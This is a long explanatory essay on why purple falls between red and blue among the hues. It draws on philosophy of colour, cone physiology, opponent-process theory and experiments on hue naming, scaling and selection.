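# Purple Between Red and Blue: What the Order of the Hues Shows About Light, the Brain and Colour Experience

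## What it means to say that purple lies between red and blue

Purple is the range of hues that people with normal colour vision place between red and blue. A colour's hue is what words such as "red", "green" and "orange" describe, leaving aside how light or vivid the colour is. Someone sorting coloured chips by resemblance can go from red through purple to blue in small steps, and a painter's colour wheel has the same order.

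Physicists order visible light by wavelength, from roughly 400 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre) at the violet end of the spectrum to roughly 700 nm at the red end. Over most of that range, the order of the hues matches the order of the wavelengths. Light of 580 nm looks yellow, light of 650 nm looks red, and light of 615 nm, halfway between them, looks orange. Purple doesn't fit this pattern, because the wavelength halfway between blue light of 450 nm and red light of 650 nm is 550 nm, which looks yellowish green. The popular-science site ZME Science presents the same puzzle as a rule of averaging that works for orange but fails for purple.

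No single wavelength between blue at 450 nm and red at 650 nm looks purple, since the colours between them are blue-green, green, yellow and orange. Light of a shorter wavelength than blue looks violet, which many people find slightly reddish, but it falls outside this range. A full purple requires a mixture, which Science News Explores' *Purple exists only in our brains* describes as long and short wavelengths from opposite ends of the spectrum.

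The mismatch interests philosophers because many of them think colours are physical features of things. If they are right, the order of the colours should have a physical basis. Wavelength, the obvious candidate, does not account for purple's place in that order. The search for a better candidate has to start with what "between" means, because the word can express two quite different claims.

### Resemblance and composition

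The similarity claim is that purple resembles both red and blue more than it resembles green. The stronger composition claim is that purple looks both reddish and bluish, as if it consisted of red and blue. In *What makes unique hues unique?*, the philosopher Valtteri Arstila distinguishes the structures corresponding to these claims and argues that philosophers have been too quick to accept the second.

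Arranging hues by resemblance alone, with each next to the ones most like it, produces a circle that runs from red through yellow, green and blue, then through purple back to red. Two routes on this circle lead from red to blue, one through purple and one through yellow and green, so "between" has to mean "on the shorter route". How much shorter that route is depends on how the hues are spaced. The Swedish Natural Colour System puts red, yellow, green and blue a quarter-turn apart, so a purple midway between red and blue sits 45 degrees from each of them and 135 degrees from green. The Munsell system uses a different spacing, based on just noticeable differences, the smallest differences that an observer can detect. Matthen points out in *Unique Hues and Colour Experience* that Munsell's circle has more of these steps from red to green by way of blue than by way of yellow. The two systems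 still agree on the order of the hues, and the similarity claim depends mostly on that order.

A circle of hues ordered by resemblance does not show that any hue is a mixture. Purple lies between red and blue, but red also lies between orange and purple, and nobody concludes that red consists of orange and purple. Matthen compares the circle to a map. Greenwich has longitude zero by convention, and giving it to Delhi instead would not change which cities lie between which. Resemblance does not establish that some places on the circle differ in kind from the rest, as they would if red were simple and purple compound.

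If purples consist of red and blue in varying proportions, a purple with more red in it will look more like red, and the whole order from red to blue follows. So composition implies similarity, as Arstila notes, but not the reverse. In his example, someone in a warm bath can tell that the water is nearer to hot than to cold, yet does not feel hot water and cold water in it.

Those who accept the composition claim divide the hues into unique and binary. A unique hue looks unmixed, while a binary hue, such as orange or purple, looks like a mixture of two unique ones. The physiologist Ewald Hering, who gave the division its present form in 1878, held that there are four unique hues: one particular red, yellow, green and blue. Unique red, for example, is the red that looks neither yellowish nor bluish. Hering explained this with his opponent-process theory, which holds that hue appearance depends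 on a red-green process and a blue-yellow process. In *Color realism and color science*, Byrne and Hilbert (2003) give the standard evidence for the distinction: an observer who adjusts one of two single-wavelength lights can produce a yellow with no trace of red or green, whereas every shade of purple is both reddish and bluish.

The colour halfway between red and blue is a magenta, which is neither red nor blue. Matthen therefore distinguishes red the colour, which is a region of the circle, from red the component of hue, which a magenta has to a moderate degree and an orange has too. In the composition claim, "reddish" refers to the component.

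The claim that purple lies between red and blue also has nothing to do with paint. A painter can make green from yellow and blue pigments, but that doesn't settle whether green looks both yellowish and bluish. The philosopher C. L. Hardin, in a passage reproduced by the MIT Open Learning Library, warns against calling the unique hues "primaries" because the word already has one meaning for pigments and another for lights.

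The history suggests that the division into unique and binary hues is not obvious to everyone who looks carefully. Goethe spent decades on colours as people experience them and put green in the same class as orange and violet. Hermann von Helmholtz held that every colour sensation is simple, because no one can separate elements in it as a listener separates pitch from timbre. The philosopher Franz Brentano insisted that green looks like a compound of blue and yellow, and when critics questioned his powers of introspection, he appealed to artist friends who agreed with him. Arstila concludes that introspection cannot establish a structure that is supposed to hold for everyone with normal colour vision. That seems right, but most of this disagreement is about green. Goethe, Hering and Brentano all counted the hues between red and blue as compound, and of the four only Helmholtz would have denied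 that purple is.

### How purple could contain red and blue

A flag can contain red and blue as separate patches, but an aubergine's skin has no red or blue patches. If its purple contains red and blue, it must contain them in some other way, and it is hard to say what that way could be.

Massin and Hämmerli (2017), in *Is Purple a Red and Blue Chessboard?*, reconstruct the difficulty as Brentano saw it when he lectured on it in Munich in 1896. It seems impossible for two different colours to fill exactly the same area of a surface at the same time. Brentano took this "impenetrability" of colours as a basic fact. Some of his contemporaries rejected it and let red and blue occupy the same place. Others accepted it and denied that purple has components. They held that purple is a simple colour that people either describe by its neighbours or mistake for a compound because its causes are complex.

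Brentano rejected both positions. He objected to the idea that purple is merely an in-between colour because people do not normally take in-between things for compounds. Nobody hears C sharp as a chord of C and D, or thinks that half past one consists of one o'clock and two o'clock. He objected to the appeal to causes because a painter who gets grey from red and green pigments does not call the grey a reddish green.

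Brentano's own solution was that a purple expanse consists of red and blue squares, alternating as on a chessboard and each too small to notice. No square has two colours, so impenetrability holds. The viewer perceives the squares "indistinctly", by which Brentano meant that she is aware of red and blue within the expanse but cannot tell where either of them is, and the expanse therefore looks purple. Brentano was describing colours as they appear, so the squares belong to the appearance itself. They are not dots of pigment or pixels on a screen, and no microscope would reveal them.

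Massin and Hämmerli's first objection starts from Brentano's further claim that colours, in this sense, exist only in so far as someone perceives them. A single square is too small for anyone to perceive, even indistinctly, because indistinct perception takes in only the board as a whole. Each square would then be an unperceived appearance. Brentano might answer that a square can exist as long as someone perceives the board it belongs to, so that a solitary blue square of that size would be impossible. Massin and Hämmerli doubt that it still makes sense to speak of a chessboard on those terms.

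Their second objection is about continuity. Every part of an evenly purple surface that a viewer picks out looks purple, whereas the chessboard has parts that are red and parts that are blue. The purple that people see therefore cannot be the same thing as the board. Brentano cannot treat them as two things either, because the visible purple would then no longer have red and blue parts, and it would share its place with the squares beneath it, which breaks impenetrability. This objection is more serious than the first because it relies only on the ordinary look of a smooth purple. The first depends on Brentano's own view that colours exist only when perceived, which someone could drop while keeping the squares.

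Massin and Hämmerli suggest that red and blue may be parts of purple without being spatial parts. Every region of the expanse would be purple and have red and blue among its parts, but the red and the blue would not occupy any place. This would preserve composition, impenetrability and continuity together. They admit the drawback that blue would then exist in two ways, spread out in space when it appears alone and without a location when it helps to make up purple. They offer the idea as a sketch.

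Arstila prefers an explanation that doesn't give hues parts. On his account, people treat certain regions of the hue circle as basic, partly because their language has words for them, and describe the hues in between by the nearest basic ones. They describe purple as "reddish blue", and this description makes it seem compound. Brentano's examples are a difficulty for this explanation, because "C sharp" and "half past one" also take their names from a neighbour, yet the names lead nobody to hear or imagine a compound. But the examples have force only if purple really does look more compound than C sharp sounds, which Arstila doubts.

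### Colours, experiences and two kinds of physicalism

So far "purple" has sometimes meant a feature of aubergines and sometimes something in the viewer, and the two need separate names. The phenomenal character of an experience is what the experience is like for the person who has it. The physical stimulus is the light that reaches the eye, or the property of a surface that shapes that light. Byrne and Hilbert warn against confusing the two. When someone looks at a tomato, her experience is an event, presumably in her brain, that represents the tomato as red. But an experience can represent red without being red, just as the word "red" can.

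The surface property that matters most is reflectance, the proportion of incoming light that a surface reflects at each visible wavelength. A purple cloth might reflect 50 per cent of the light at 450 nm, 10 per cent at 550 nm and 50 per cent at 650 nm. Those proportions stay the same when the cloth is moved from daylight to lamplight, although the light coming off it changes, so reflectance is a promising candidate for what colour is. But surfaces with quite different reflectances can look exactly alike. Byrne and Hilbert therefore identify purple with a reflectance-type, a set of reflectances grouped by how they look, rather than with a single reflectance.

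Their view is a version of colour physicalism, the thesis that colours are physical properties of objects. Physicalism about experience is a different thesis, that having an experience is nothing over and above physical facts, such as facts about the brain. A person can accept either thesis and reject the other.

The philosopher John Searle comes close to holding only the first. Byrne (2006), in *Color and the Mind-Body Problem*, reports Searle's view that science may redefine "red" as a kind of reflectance and leave out nothing that matters about tomatoes, but that redefining the experience of red in a similar way would leave out the experience itself, which is not physical. Hardin holds only the second. Dedrick (1996), in *Can Colour be Reduced to Anything?*, says Hardin reduces colour experiences to states of the nervous system but denies that they reduce to any property of external objects.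 Byrne thinks Searle has misplaced the difficulty, because he finds it hard to explain how a colour could be a way of reflecting light but sees no comparable problem in how an experience could be a brain process.

The distinction matters for purple because a fact about its place among the hues might count against one thesis but not the other. If reflectances turn out to lack the order that the hues have, colour physicalism faces a serious problem, but Hardin could accept that result without changing his view.

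### Where the order could come from

The order may come from the stimulus. Purple's place would then reflect some physical relation among lights or surfaces that is more complex than the order of single wavelengths. Colour physicalists have reason to look for such a relation because, according to the structural-mismatch argument, colours cannot be reflectances unless both are ordered by similarity in the same way.

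Another is that the order comes from the nervous system, which compares signals from different receptors in the eye and might arrange the hues in a circle in the process. Popular accounts usually give this explanation. Science News Explores describes the brain bending the straight line of the spectrum round until red and blue meet. Live Science's *Does the color purple really exist?* goes further and quotes a researcher who says the brain "makes something that's actually not out there in the world". That is a separate claim, because a brain could impose an order on properties that objects really have, just as an alphabetical index imposes one on real towns.

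The first two possibilities can combine. The vision scientist J. D. Mollon, whom Matthen discusses, calls explanations of the unique hues "constitutional" if they appeal to how the visual system is organised and "ecological" if they appeal to significant features of the surroundings. He adds that both kinds of explanation can be correct, because the visual system may have evolved to match something in the world.

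The remaining possibility is that the order comes from neither light nor the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Color* (1997, revised 2024) lists several theories that leave room for this. Primitivists hold that colours are simple qualities that cannot be reduced to reflectances or to anything else in physics. The realists among them believe that objects have these qualities, and can say that purple resembles red and blue simply because of what the three qualities are. Like colour physicalists, they believe that things have their colours whether or not anyone is looking. Watkins and Shech defend this belief in *The Metaphysics of Color* (2025) and acknowledge that it is a minority opinion. Other philosophers place the qualities in the mind and deny that they are identical with anything in the brain. For them, the resemblance between purple and red is a relation between non-physical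 qualities, even if each quality occurs only when a particular brain state does.

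## How the eye and brain turn light into a hue between red and blue

### Light from both ends of the spectrum

The spectrum is a line, and nothing in the physics of light joins its two ends. The energy of a photon, or particle of light, is inversely proportional to its wavelength. In *The Science of Colour and Colour Vision*, Byrne and Hilbert give that energy as about 3.1 electron-volts at 400 nm (violet) and 1.8 at 700 nm (red). Violet and red light therefore differ in energy more than any other two colours in the spectrum, yet violet looks more like red than green does.

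Most light contains many wavelengths. Its full physical description is a spectral power distribution, which gives the share of the light's power at each wavelength. Under a lamp with equal power at every wavelength, the light from the purple cloth in the earlier example is five times as strong at 450 nm and at 650 nm as at 550 nm.

Purples of this kind are non-spectral, meaning that no single wavelength has the same hue. Unwin notes in *Why Do Colours Look The Way They Do?* that most purples are non-spectral. A single wavelength can, however, produce violet, the slightly reddish blue at the short end of the spectrum. People often use "violet" and "purple" for the same colours, but the redness of each needs its own explanation, because a purple mixture contains long-wave light, which looks red on its own, while violet light of 420 nm contains none.

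*A new transformation of cone responses to opponent color responses* (Pridmore, 2021) gives roughly 442 nm and 613 nm as the best pair of wavelengths for mixing the hues missing from the spectrum. Pridmore includes the purest red among them, because every red in the spectrum looks slightly yellowish. These hues therefore run from just beyond violet, through purple, to a red with no yellow in it.

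### Three kinds of cone, and lights that match

Colour vision depends mainly on the cones, three types of receptor cell in the retina. They are labelled S, M and L because they are most sensitive to short, middle and long wavelengths. Pridmore averaged 16 published sets of measurements and put the peaks at about 442, 535 and 566 nm. Each type responds to a wide range of wavelengths, and the ranges of M and L overlap heavily.

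A single cone cannot distinguish a change of wavelength from a change of intensity, because its response depends only on how many photons it absorbs. Patterson, Neitz and Neitz (2019), in *Reconciling Color Vision Models With Midget Ganglion Cell Receptive Fields*, illustrate this with an M-cone. It is equally likely to absorb a photon of 467 nm or one of 582 nm, so it responds identically to equal amounts of the two lights, although one looks blue and the other yellow. It is twice as likely to absorb a photon of 535 nm, but doubling the intensity of the 467 nm light makes up the difference. The visual system can get information about wavelength only by comparing the responses of different types of cone.

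Even together, the three cone types discard most of the detail in a light. A spectral power distribution sampled every 10 nm from 400 to 700 nm contains 31 numbers, and the cones reduce these to three. *Color Vision*, an online textbook chapter, explains that infinitely many different lights would therefore produce the same three cone responses. Lights that differ physically but match in colour are called metamers.

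Byrne and Hilbert describe the standard test, in which an observer looks at a circle divided into two halves on a plain neutral background. The halves look the same if and only if they produce the same output from each type of cone. An experimenter can therefore match any light with a mixture of only three others, though sometimes one of the three has to be added to the light being matched. A screen can show the colour of an aubergine in the same way, without reproducing the light that comes from one. Because the cones reduce any light to three outputs, details of the spectrum that leave those outputs unchanged cannot explain why purple lies between red and blue.

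The three numbers also show why no single wavelength can produce a full purple. A purple mixture stimulates the S-cones strongly, while its long-wave part stimulates the L-cones more than the M-cones, and no single wavelength does both. *Sensations from a single M-cone depend on the activity of surrounding S-cones* gives the relative numbers of photons that the cones absorb from two lights. For light of 475 nm, which looks pure blue to an average observer, the figures are 47 for S, 31 for M and 18 for L. For pure green light of 520 nm, they are 1.8, 89 and 68. The M-cones absorb more than the L-cones in both cases, and the L-cones absorb more only at longer wavelengths, where the S-cones hardly respond.

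In the theory of Thomas Young and Hermann von Helmholtz, as Hurvich and Jameson (1957) describe it in *An Opponent-Process Theory of Color Vision*, each type of cone has its own nerve fibre and its own sensation: red, green, and blue or violet. Every other colour is a blend of these three. The theory easily explains purple as a blend of the red and blue sensations, but it has difficulty explaining yellow. It makes yellow an equal blend of red and green, but yellow does not look reddish and greenish in the way that purple looks reddish and bluish. Byrne and Hilbert add that the so-called "red" cones are most sensitive to yellow-green light, and that no light stimulates the M-cones alone, so the theory has no good account of a green that is neither yellowish nor bluish.

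### Two differences and a circle of hues

Hering inferred his two processes from which hues can combine. Purple looks both reddish and bluish, but no colour seems to be both reddish and greenish, or both yellowish and bluish. He therefore took red and green to be opposite states of one process, and yellow and blue to be opposite states of the other. Unwin compares this to a forearm, which can move up and left at the same time but not up and down.

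Hering added a third process for white and black. He placed all three in the nervous system, and Hurvich and Jameson say that some of his critics wrongly took him to be describing the light-sensitive chemicals in the retina. His theory is therefore compatible with three types of cone, provided that later cells combine their outputs in the right way. The simplest proposal is a pair of subtractions:

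red-green = L − M

yellow-blue = (L + M) − S

A colour looks reddish when its red-green signal is positive and greenish when that signal is negative. It looks yellowish when its yellow-blue signal is positive and bluish when that signal is negative. If a signal is zero, the colour has neither hue in that pair.

Suppose that a light produces responses of L = 1.0, M = 0.7 and S = 2.0, in arbitrary units. The red-green signal is 1.0 − 0.7 = +0.3, which is red. The yellow-blue signal is 1.7 − 2.0 = −0.3, which is blue. Since the two are equally strong, the formulas predict an even purple. Keeping L + M at 1.7 and changing the balance of the cones gives the other hues:

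| Predicted hue | L | M | S | Red-green | Yellow-blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Purple | 1.0 | 0.7 | 2.0 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Blue | 0.85 | 0.85 | 2.0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Blue-green | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Green | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Yellow-green | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.4 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| Yellow | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.4 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Orange | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.4 | +0.3 | +0.3 |

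On a graph with red-green along one axis and yellow-blue along the other, these eight points surround the centre, where both signals are zero and the colour is grey. A point's direction from the centre gives its hue, and its distance gives a rough measure of how vivid the colour is, so signals of +0.6 and −0.6 would give the same hue as the purple in the table, but more vivid. Hurvich and Jameson express hue as a proportion by ignoring the signs and dividing each signal by the sum of the two. On that measure, the purple in the table is 50 per cent red and 50 per cent blue.

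The similarity claim follows from these positions. Purple has the same red-green signal as red and the same yellow-blue signal as blue, and it differs from green in both. A single signed signal could not produce this arrangement, because it would put all the hues on a line.

Single wavelengths fill only part of the circle. From long waves to short, the hue starts at a yellowish red and passes through yellow, green and blue, but it never returns to its starting point. Mixtures fill the gap, because in this simple model the signals of two lights add. A long-wave light that gives L = 1.0, M = 0.3 and S = 0 has signals of +0.7 and +1.3, a yellowish orange. A short-wave light that gives L = 0.1, M = 0.2 and S = 2.0 has signals of −0.1 and −1.7, which is almost pure blue. Together they produce +0.6 and −0.4, a reddish purple, because the yellow in the first light cancels most of the blue in the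 second and leaves red with some blue.

This is why averaging the wavelengths in a mixture fails to predict its hue. The visual system has access only to the combined cone responses, not to the average wavelength. A mixture of 450 nm and 650 nm light produces quite different responses from 550 nm light, which strongly stimulates the M and L cones but barely affects the S cones.

### Why violet looks reddish

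The short-wave light in that example has a red-green signal of −0.1, so the formulas predict that it will look slightly greenish. But real light from the short end of the spectrum looks slightly reddish.

No weighting of L and M alone can fix the error, as the photon counts for pure blue and pure green show. Pure blue is neither reddish nor greenish, so its red-green signal should be zero, but L − M is 18 − 31 = −13. Multiplying M by 0.58 would bring that signal to zero, but it would also give pure green light a signal of 68 − 52 = +16, so green would look reddish.

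Adding some of the S response to the red side solves the problem. If the red-green signal is L + 0.28S − M, it is about zero for the blue light and −20 for the green one. Below 475 nm, the S-cone response rises towards its peak while the M-cone response falls, so the signal turns positive and the light should look reddish. On this account, the S-cones make violet look reddish as well as blue.

Many models have some version of this. Patterson and colleagues report that measurements of hue perception point to L + S against M for red-green, and M + S against L for blue-yellow. Pridmore proposes (S + L) − M for red-green and L − S for yellow-blue. The short-wave receptors already contributed to redness in Hurvich and Jameson's model, whose red-green process adds the responses of the short-wave and long-wave pigments and subtracts twice the response of the middle-wave pigment. The purple in the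 worked example is still both reddish and bluish in all these versions, although the proportions change.

Pridmore also objects to the traditional formulas on the grounds that the L-cones alone cannot be responsible for pure red, which does not occur in the spectrum and requires some short-wave light. The formulas already imply this, because long-wave light gives a positive yellow-blue signal that only a response from the S-cones can bring to zero, as in the first row of the table, so violet is a better reason for changing them.

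Researchers disagree about how the S-cones add redness. *When Do Short-Wave Cones Signal Blue or Red?* mentions two older proposals, one in which S-cone signals contribute to redness directly and one in which they do so by inhibiting M-cone signals. Another model, by Russell and Karen De Valois, starts with cells that compare only L-cone and M-cone signals and adds the output of S-cone cells at a later stage. Patterson and colleagues object that there is no direct evidence of circuits that combine those two pathways. In a more recent theory, hue depends on a small group of retinal cells that get input from nearby S-cones as well as from L- or M-cones. Anatomists have found wiring broadly like this, but the cells' contribution to colour perception remains unknown, according to *Local variations in L/M ratio influence the detection and color naming*.

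Webster (2020) recounts in *The Verriest Lecture* that early recordings from cells between the eye and the cortex implied that violet should look greenish-blue. Nerve cells subtract the output of one type of cone from that of another, and this report calls the results cone-opponent signals. This mismatch with how violet actually looks is one reason not to assume that cone-opponent signals are Hering's red-green and yellow-blue processes.

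### Measuring redness by cancelling it

Hering gave no numbers for his processes. Hurvich and Jameson measured them using his idea that opposite hues exclude each other. If yellow and blue are opposites, the right amount of blue light should remove the yellow from another light, and the amount needed should show how yellow that light was.

They measured two observers, H and J, whose initials match their own. To measure yellowness, the experimenter showed the observer a series of single-wavelength lights that looked yellowish, from yellow-green to yellow-red. The observer added blue light of a fixed wavelength to each until it looked neither yellow nor blue, ignoring any red or green that remained. They measured blueness the same way with a yellow light, greenness with a red light, and redness with a green light. The cancelling lights for observer H had wavelengths of 475 nm (blue), 500 nm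 (green), 580 nm (yellow) and 700 nm (red), and those for J were within about 10 nm of these.

The results form two curves. The yellow-blue curve shows blue at short wavelengths and yellow at long ones, and crosses zero once, at pure green. The red-green curve crosses zero twice, at pure blue and at pure yellow. It shows green between those points and red at shorter and longer wavelengths. To remove the redness of a violet light, the observers had to add green light, just as they did for an orange one.

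So the two ends of the spectrum resemble each other in that both contain some redness. From the shortest wavelength to the longest, the two curves give red-blue, pure blue, blue-green, pure green, yellow-green, pure yellow and yellow-red. The only hues missing from the spectrum are those between violet and pure red.

That omission matters for purple because the curves describe single wavelengths, and a full purple is a mixture. Predicting its hue from the curves means adding the values for its components. Vila-Tomás, Hernández-Cámara and Malo (2023), in *Artificial psychophysics questions classical hue cancellation experiments*, cite earlier work showing that this addition is only approximately right. The experiment therefore supports the general prediction that a mixture of long-wave and short-wave light will look reddish and bluish, but it is less reliable for predicting how much red and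 how much blue a particular purple will seem to contain.

### The same curves from a network that does nothing

Hurvich and Jameson assumed that their curves were directly related to activity in the visual nervous system. Vila-Tomás and colleagues tested whether the curves could support that assumption by running the experiment on artificial networks that had no opponent process.

Each network received three numbers for a light and output the same three numbers. A program then took a nearly single-wavelength test light and adjusted the amounts of four cancelling lights until the network's output for the combination matched its output for grey. The cancelling lights had the same wavelengths that observer H had used.

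The researchers tried this with three kinds of input: standard L, M and S cone responses; the red, green and blue values of a digital image; and values already in opponent form. All three produced red-green and yellow-blue curves very similar to the human ones. Because a network without an opponent stage can produce these curves, they do not prove that the human brain has one.

Vila-Tomás and colleagues explain the result by the way lights mix. The four cancelling lights form two roughly complementary pairs, one running from blue to yellow and the other from red to green. Finding how much of each light turns a test light grey amounts to locating the test light along those two lines. The answer depends on the cones and the chosen lights, and hardly at all on what happens to the cones' signals afterwards. When the researchers tried other cancelling lights, the curves generally matched Hurvich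 and Jameson's less well, and the best match came at or very near the original choice.

The program looked for a match with grey, whereas a human observer shown a violet light had to judge when the redness had gone but the blueness remained, and this difference could matter. Vila-Tomás and colleagues do not think it is fundamental, because the observer could have gone on to cancel the blue as well and reached grey. That is a good answer to the question of where the curves come from. But a network that copies its input cannot judge that violet contains red, and the experimenters needed judgements of that kind to choose the cancelling lights. Vila-Tomás and colleagues accept that the choice may have depended on the unique hues, and they do not claim that the unique hues are a product of the experiment.

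Hurvich and Jameson's results therefore remain good evidence that two people saw redness in violet light and that a measurable amount of green light removed it, but poor evidence about the neural wiring that made violet look reddish.

The criticism also affects Pridmore's proposal. Pridmore compared the cone measurements with 15 sets of opponent curves from hue-cancellation experiments. The S, M and L sensitivities peaked within about 3 nm of the peaks for blue, green and yellow, and Pridmore took this as a sign that the cones feed the hue processes directly. But if the shape of such curves depends mainly on the cones and the cancelling lights, the close match is little evidence of how the cones connect to the hue processes.

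### From signals to appearance

Opponent-process theory would explain much if it were true, including the contrast that impressed Hering. On this theory, purple can look both reddish and bluish because red and blue belong to different processes, while a reddish green would require one process to be in opposite states at once.

Hurvich and Jameson also held that each process tends to swing back after stimulation, which would explain why staring at a purple patch leaves a yellowish-green afterimage. They assumed that the yellow-blue process gains strength faster than the red-green one as light gets brighter, by about 20 per cent for a tenfold increase. An evenly balanced purple should then become bluer in brighter light, and violets do shift that way. For people without a working red-green process, the purple in the table would lose its +0.3 and look blue. Under the model, everything from violet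 to blue-green, at the short-wavelength end of the spectrum, should also look blue to them. The older theory of three independent sensations had no simple explanation for why colour-blind people lose hues in pairs.

To explain any of this, the theory must add to its two subtractions the assumption that the resulting signals determine how colours look. On this assumption, a positive red-green signal makes a colour look reddish, and a zero signal in one process makes the hue look unmixed. Hurvich and Jameson made this assumption by associating each process directly with a pair of sensory qualities, though they did not claim to know which events in the nervous system the processes were.

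The explanation of why purple looks like a compound depends mainly on the assumption. The same cone responses can be combined in a different pair of subtractions, such as S − 2M and 2L − S. The even purple in the table, with L = 1.0, M = 0.7 and S = 2.0, then has signals of +0.6 and 0. Red has +0.3 and +0.3, and orange has 0 and +0.6. Purple and orange now each have a single active signal, and red is the even mixture of the two.

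These formulas contain the same information as the original pair and put the hues in the same order round the circle. Purple is still between red and blue, so the similarity claim does not depend on which pair the brain uses. The composition claim does depend on the pair, and deriving it from the theory requires evidence that the visual system uses a red-green and a yellow-blue signal, and that people see a hue as mixed when both are active. Byrne and Hilbert now regard the simple version of the theory as "at best a very rough approximation", because the cells physiologists have found do not match the processes it requires.

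## Tests of whether people see purple as red plus blue

The composition claim is about how purple looks, so the most direct evidence comes from people who name, rate and choose colours. Hue cancellation relied on such judgements, but the experimenters told observers in advance to remove red, yellow, green or blue, so the results could not show that those four were the right hues to ask about. Later researchers have looked for tests that rely on fewer assumptions.

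### Describing purple without the word "purple"

Researchers can test whether a colour name is essential by having observers describe colours without it. In 1966 Charles Sternheim and Robert Boynton studied how observers name single-wavelength lights from the long-wavelength end of the spectrum. Boynton recalls in *Insights gained from naming the OSA colors* that the observers needed both "red" and "yellow" to rate these lights, but did not need "orange". In 1981 Fuld, Wooten and Whalen used the same method to study purple and found that observers did not need "purple" either.

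This is probably the best behavioural evidence that people see purple as red plus blue. The argument is that "red-blue" describes purple, but no name other than "red" describes pure red. *Cone Photoreceptor Sensitivities and Unique Hue Chromatic Responses* also uses this asymmetry to defend the four unique hues.

Arstila's example of a warm bath suggests another reading. A bather could rate the water as 60 per cent hot and 40 per cent cold without needing the word "warm". Ratings of purple may likewise give its position between two reference points rather than list its parts. But anyone who takes this view still has to explain why red and blue work as reference points for purple, while orange and purple work less well for red. If the reason is partly language, as Arstila thinks, people with a different language or upbringing might choose other reference points.

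In hue scaling, a widely used method related to the 1966 one, people say how much red, yellow, green and blue they see in each colour. Malkoc, Kay and Webster (2005), in *Variations in normal color vision. IV. Binary hues and hue scaling*, had 59 students do this for 24 colours spaced evenly round a circle. The students had one button for each of the four hues and pressed at least five times per colour. For example, three presses for blue and two for red meant a purple that was 60 per cent blue. Because there was no button for purple, the task can measure how much red and blue people assign to a purple without showing that they would describe it that way unprompted.

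Conway, Malik-Moraleda and Gibson (2022), in *Hering's opponent-colors theory fails a key test in a non-Western culture*, report that Bosten and Boehm asked people to rate the proportions of teal, purple, orange and lime in a set of colours. People did this as reliably as they rate proportions of the unique hues. In such a scheme a red would count as part purple and part orange, so the reliability of ordinary hue scaling is no evidence that purple consists of red and blue rather than red of purple and orange.

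Reliable ratings can still be incomplete. Someone might rate a pure red as half purple and half orange every time she sees it, and still feel that the description leaves out the colour's most obvious quality. Sternheim and Boynton's method was meant to detect such omissions. Bosten and Boehm's result is therefore a serious problem for arguments from hue scaling but a smaller one for the argument from unnecessary names.

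### How precisely people can find a pure hue

If four hues look unmixed, people should be able to pick them out. In *Unique hues as revealed by unique-hue selecting versus partial hue-matching*, Logvinenko and Geithner asked 173 inexperienced observers to select the coloured papers whose hue was unique. Only 55, about a third, selected exactly four. The others chose anywhere from none to nine. Logvinenko and Geithner attribute this to the instruction, because novices are unclear about what it means for a hue to be irreducible to others. That explanation is compatible with the theory of four unique hues, but it also means that most people don't apply the distinction between simple and compound hues without training.

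In *No difference in variability of unique hue selections and binary hue selections*, Bosten and Lawrance-Owen (2014) measured how consistently people chose hues, without using the word "unique". They reasoned that a red with no other hue in it should be easier to find again than an orange, since many oranges look like mixtures of red and yellow. Fifty people in Cambridge looked at a ring of 25 coloured segments and tapped, for example, "a red that is neither too orange nor too purple". A second ring then offered a finer choice around that colour. Each person chose each of eight hues 20 times over two sessions. Four were unique hues, and the others were orange, purple, blue-green and yellow-green.

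The raw scatter of these choices is hard to compare between hues, because a step of a given size on the ring is easier to see in some regions than in others. Bosten and Lawrance-Owen therefore estimated how much scatter to expect at each hue's position and compared the actual scatter with that estimate. People chose blue, yellow, green and orange more consistently than expected, but not red, purple or blue-green. A second experiment, with 58 people in San Diego and a ring of 90 segments, gave much the same pattern.

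The division into unique and binary hues does not predict which hues are easy to find. In the second experiment, people were less consistent with purple, relative to expectation, than with any other hue, which fits the composition claim. But people found orange, which is also supposed to be a mixture, more reliably than pure red. Purple's poor result may therefore have nothing to do with its being a mixture.

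The result counts against the composition claim only if purity makes a hue easier to find. Bosten and Lawrance-Owen call this a reasonable assumption, and it is, but a hue could look pure over a fairly wide range. Their instructions also asked for a red midway between orange and purple, and people can find the middle of a range without considering whether the colour there contains any yellow or blue.

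The evidence on fine discrimination is more favourable to Hering. In his theory, pure blue is the boundary between greenish blues and the reddish blues that lead towards purple. *Is discrimination enhanced at a category boundary?* reports experiments on whether people detect smaller colour differences at such boundaries. They did at the boundary between reddish and greenish hues, which runs through pure blue and pure yellow, but not at pure green, which divides yellowish hues from bluish ones. At pure red, on the other side of purple, the result depended on the direction in which the experimenters varied the colour. There is therefore some evidence that the visual system treats the point where blue begins to look reddish as special, but the evidence is less clear for the point where red begins to look bluish.

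### Whether a person's red and blue predict their purple

People with normal colour vision disagree a good deal about which red is pure and which blue is pure. If purple is a combination of the two, these disagreements should affect which purple looks evenly balanced to each person. Someone whose pure blue is greener than average will see some redness in blues that other people call pure, so her balanced purple should be bluer than theirs.

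Malkoc and colleagues tested this with 73 students. To find each student's purple, they showed the student one colour at a time and asked whether it was too blue or too red, while a computer adjusted the colour until the two answers were equally likely. They found the other seven hues in the same way. The students' purples were only weakly related to their reds (a correlation of 0.23) and to their blues (0.31). The correlation with the average of a student's red and blue was slightly higher, at 0.40, which accounts for 16 per cent of the variation in purple. Among the 21 most consistent students, this correlation fell to 0.22, too low to distinguish from chance in so small a group.

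Unreliable measurement partly explains these results, which seem to count against the composition claim. The students' purple settings in one session correlated at only 0.39 with their own settings in the next, and the correlation was hardly higher among the 21 most consistent students, so nothing could predict the settings very well.

The hue-scaling results are harder to explain in this way. Among the 30 most consistent students in that experiment, ratings of a typical purple correlated at 0.62 from one day to the next, but their correlations with ratings of a typical red and a typical blue were −0.04 and −0.06. The students had described the purple entirely in terms of red, yellow, green and blue, yet their differences over purple were almost unrelated to their differences over red or blue.

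Two other experiments also found little or no correlation between people's choices of purple and their choices of red and blue. When 53 students picked the best example of each colour from a palette, their purples had correlations of 0.15 with their reds and 0.01 with their blues. Manalansan, Whitehead and Webster (2025), in *Warm versus cool colors and their relation to color perception*, told observers to set each binary hue to an equal balance of its two components, which should have made purple's correlations with red and blue as strong as possible. Among the 19 observers in the analysis, the correlations were −0.02 with red and −0.06 with blue. The sample is too small to be strong evidence on its own, as Manalansan and colleagues acknowledge.

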